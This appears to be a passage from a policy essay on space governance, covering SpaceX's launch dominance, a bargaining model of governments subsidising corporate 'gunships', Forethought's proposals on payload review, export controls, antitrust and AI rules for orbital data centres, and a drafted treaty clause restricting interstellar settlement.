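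SpaceX is now central to both industries. *Outsourcing the final frontier* calculates that SpaceX's share of all mass launched to orbit rose from under 10% in 2014 to nearly 80% in 2025, and its share of American launches by mass was 94%. Reusable rockets pay off only if they fly often, and SpaceX had too few customers, so it created demand by building the Starlink internet network. In 2025, 72% of its launches carried Starlink satellites. The company has also owned Musk's AI developer, xAI, since early 2026. SpaceX told investors that nearly $23 trillion of its $28.5 trillion potential market was in AI for businesses. An AI company without rockets may therefore have to buy launches from a competitor.

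The US government depends on SpaceX too. In 2025 Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts during a quarrel with Musk, who threatened to retire the Dragon capsule that takes American astronauts to the space station. *Outsourcing the final frontier* argues that rivalry with China discourages the government from restraining the company, just as European governments once protected their East India Companies for fear of losing ground to one another.

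China faces a similar incentive, though the state owns its main launch company, which had 93% of the domestic market in 2025. China plans to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030 and is developing a lunar base with Russia. AlixPartners, a consultancy, reports that China plans to add 2,800 satellites to its orbital computing network. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Space* (2025) reports serious concern that the first nation to establish itself on the Moon could keep others out, despite the treaty. A government that fears this is unlikely to slow its own companies down.

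### Why a government might arm its companies

*The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce* (Davies, Francois and Polanco, 2026) tries to explain why a government might pay its companies to develop ways of harming rivals even though the Outer Space Treaty makes governments liable for the damage.

In their model, two countries with one company each compete for resources worth c. Each government announces a subsidy for "gunships", which stand for anything that helps a company take resources from its rival, including blockades and stolen secrets. The governments then negotiate a treaty that bans gunships and divides the resources. If the talks fail, the home company builds g gunships, its rival builds g*, and they fight. The home company can expect to win a share of g ÷ (g + g*).

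Neither government will accept less from a treaty than it expects from fighting. A treaty also saves both countries the cost of their fleets, m and m*, and they divide that saving according to their bargaining strength, which is α for the home country and 1 − α for the other. The home country's share under the treaty is therefore

g ÷ (g + g*) + [α × m* − (1 − α) × m] ÷ c.

The subsidy improves a government's terms without costing it anything, because nobody builds the gunships once both sides have signed the treaty. Davies and colleagues prove that if neither government offers a subsidy, the outcome is not an equilibrium. They also find that if the home country builds gunships more cheaply and bargains at least as well, it gets more than half of the resources.

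The model predicts that each government will offer to pay half its company's costs if the two countries bargain equally well, the cost of a fleet rises with the square of its size, and gunships cost the lagging country four times as much.

| Who subsidises | Leading country's share | Lagging country's share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 33% |
| Only the leading country | 69% | 31% |
| Only the lagging country | 65% | 35% |
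| Both | 67% | 33% |

Each government gains about two percentage points by subsidising alone, so both subsidise and end up with the split they started with. (Davies and colleagues say the saved costs also favour the stronger country, but with these numbers that part of the formula is zero when both subsidise.) The leading country's advantage comes from its cheaper gunships. With this kind of cost, the ratio between the fleets is the square root of the ratio between the costs. If AGI made one country's gunships 10,000 times cheaper than its rival's, that country would expect a fleet 100 times as large, and a treaty would give it 99% of the resources. Weaker states therefore have a reason to negotiate before the costs diverge.

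Davies and colleagues use privateers, private ships that governments licensed to rob enemy merchants, as their historical parallel. European powers banned privateering in the Paris Declaration of 1856. The United States refused to sign, partly because it had a small navy and relied on privateers in wartime. Its refusal fits the idea that a state won't give up its means of fighting unless the treaty leaves it at least as well off.

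The model is less convincing on why governments would arm companies instead of themselves. Davies and colleagues think the Outer Space Treaty forbids governments to use such force. But the peaceful-purposes rule they rely on covers only celestial bodies, and governments are responsible for what their companies do in space anyway. Governments also have ordinary reasons to fund the industry. The United States spent $62 billion on space in 2022, largely through NASA and the military, and most of that can be explained without a theory of treaty bargaining.

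### Forethought's policy list

Forethought's 2026 list includes five ideas that governments or donors could start on now. An institute for space and AI would be the easiest, since it needs money and staff but not government consent. Forethought wants a "CSET for space", modeled on the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank. It thinks even a small budget could matter because the space industry apparently spends only tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying.

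That figure is rough, and spending may be low only because the industry has faced little opposition. Starlink made about $4.4 billion in profit in 2025, so SpaceX could easily spend more if a bill threatened it. Companies have fought hard over such privileges before. In 1693 a parliamentary inquiry found that the English East India Company had been bribing politicians with its own shares. Other organisations already study questions close to the institute's. CSET has published *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market*, and Brookings has examined how AI is changing the space industry. The institute would add most by working on self-replication and very large claims, which need people who understand both AI and space.

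Forethought also proposes intense review of every payload going beyond Earth orbit. The FAA already leads a review of whether a payload threatens public safety, national security or American treaty obligations. Checking whether a payload could copy itself would need new criteria and more engineers, but perhaps no new law. Companies would object to delays, though only a few launches a year go beyond Earth orbit. The Commerce Department may be about to weaken the existing check. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Proposes ‘Space Commerce Certification’ Process* explains that the FAA could accept the proposed Commerce certificate as meeting the national security and treaty parts of its review.

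A 2019 launch gives good evidence that the current review misses small things. In February of that year a Falcon 9 launched the Israeli lander Beresheet from Florida. The lander carried a miniature archive containing thousands of dehydrated tardigrades, microscopic animals known for surviving harsh conditions. The head of the foundation that supplied the archive later said he hadn't told the Israeli team about them. The tardigrades were almost certainly harmless, but a self-copying payload might weigh only 30 grams, and its owner would have far more reason to hide it.

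Export controls on replication technology would be harder to design, because a self-copying factory consists of mining machines, furnaces, robots and chips, which all have ordinary uses. American controls on satellites are a discouraging precedent. In 1999 Congress put commercial satellites under the same rules as weapons, after American companies had helped China investigate failed launches. European manufacturers began selling satellites without American parts, American companies lost business, and the government relaxed the rules in 2014. The controls also did not stop China from learning to build good satellites.

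Controls would also prolong an early lead unless the leading country accepted limits on itself, because they would stop rivals from buying machines that it already had. China would probably see the controls as an attempt to hold it back. American exporters would resist too, and the new space transportation policy directs officials to promote sales abroad, possibly by updating export controls.

Laws against monopoly in space would have to deal with a company that became dominant mainly by being cheaper. American antitrust law lets companies outcompete their rivals as long as they don't exclude them unfairly, so breaking up a natural monopoly would probably take a new statute. *Outsourcing the final frontier* doubts that any government will weaken its leading space company during a race with a rival power, and instead suggests ways to depend on that company less. Governments could write competition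 and data access into their contracts, pay to keep a second launch provider in business, appoint a director to the company's board, or buy a minority stake, as the United States has done with the chipmaker Intel. Artemis partners could also pool their orders to support an alternative.

Paying for a second provider seems the most realistic of these options because governments already do it, but NASA's efforts didn't prevent SpaceX from reaching 94% of the American market. A minority stake could backfire by giving the government a financial interest in the company's dominance. The argument for acting early is stronger. Parliament ended the East India Company's monopoly on trade with India only in 1813, more than two centuries after its founding, and by then many powerful people depended on the company.

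The last idea is to keep data centres in orbit under their home country's AI rules. A satellite stays under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it, so American law can apply to an American satellite. But American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless its text indicates otherwise. In 1990 Congress passed an act to extend patent law to inventions made or used on American spacecraft, and AI laws may need similar wording.

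Rules about developers or customers are easier to apply. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers systems whose output people use in the EU, wherever the computers are. Rules about buildings, water and electricity grids don't transfer to orbit, and companies see escaping them as a benefit. CBS News reports that in the midterm elections American voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centres.

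An operator could also register its satellites in a country with no AI law. Shipowners similarly choose lenient registries so often that Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together account for more than two-fifths of the world's merchant tonnage. Larger countries could respond by denying such satellites launches, ground stations or customers. The FCC already requires foreign satellite operators to get permission before serving the American market.

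Companies would resist extra rules, and other governments might resent how much control those rules gave Washington. Szondy writes that each Starmind satellite would generate up to 250 kilowatts, so a million would generate up to 250 gigawatts, more than two and a half times the roughly 96 gigawatts that AlixPartners expects all the world's data centres to use by 2030. If SpaceX built half of them, most of the world's computing could end up in satellites under American jurisdiction. Other states could count the satellites and estimate their power from the size of their panels, but they couldn't send inspectors to see what the chips were doing.

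### Drafting a clause for other stars

MacAskill's suggestion in his essay for Forethought, that travel and claims beyond the solar system should depend on international agreement, is specific enough to test. A first draft might read:

> No party shall send, or let its nationals send, any mission to settle or use resources beyond the solar system, and no party shall recognise ownership of anything there, except under an agreement open to all states. Missions verified as scientific are exempt.

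A company could avoid the agreement by moving its registration to a country that hasn't signed and has its own rockets. If it bought a launch from an American firm instead, the United States could refuse permission. Refusing to recognise the company's claim would do little, because settlers at another star don't need a court on Earth to accept their title. The clause should therefore bar parties from giving such a mission any help, including by selling parts, launches or laser power. Only about a dozen countries have launched their own satellites, so an agreement among them would cover nearly every route off Earth. It would also need the rule that a named state is responsible for every copy of a machine. Otherwise, a company could have its probe built on an asteroid by machines that no government had registered.

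A state that withdraws is harder to deal with. If the clause copied Article XVI of the Outer Space Treaty, a government could give notice, spend the one-year notice period building and then launch lawfully. North Korea exploited the three-month notice period in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended the announcement a day before it took effect, and claimed in 2003 that only one more day was needed. The clause should set a long notice period that starts over whenever a state suspends its withdrawal.

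A longer notice period for withdrawal gives other states more time to respond, but it can't force anyone to stay. Governments could discourage withdrawal by making a state that leaves forfeit its guaranteed share of the solar system. That would deter a country that expected to need its share, but not one so far ahead that it expected to take everything anyway. The clause will therefore work only while several powers remain roughly matched.

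The exemption for science has a different weakness. Inspectors can examine a probe before launch, but its owners can send it new software afterwards, as engineers have done with the Voyagers for decades. A probe with a robotic arm and a small workshop for spare parts might look like a science mission at inspection and later receive instructions for building a factory. Inspectors would therefore have to judge a probe by what its equipment could do with any software. This would rule out some useful self-repairing probes, although governments could still approve those individually.

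With these changes, the clause might read:

> No party shall send beyond the solar system, or help anyone send, an object that could build or copy machines with any instructions it might later receive, except under an agreement open to all states. No party shall claim, grant or recognise ownership of anything beyond the solar system without such an agreement. Withdrawal takes effect ten years after notice, and any suspension restarts that period. A party that withdraws gives up its guaranteed share of resources within the solar system.

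The last sentence depends on a wider deal about the solar system, so it would have to wait for a treaty. The other two could come sooner. The FAA could adopt the test for self-copying payloads when it rewrites its launch rules in 2027, and the United Nations working group could include both sentences in the principles it has to finish that year. Companies have little reason to oppose them, since a ban on interstellar settlement would disrupt no current business. But once they are adopted, China's agreement matters more than any other country's, because American companies would start asking for a repeal as soon as a Chinese probe looked possible.
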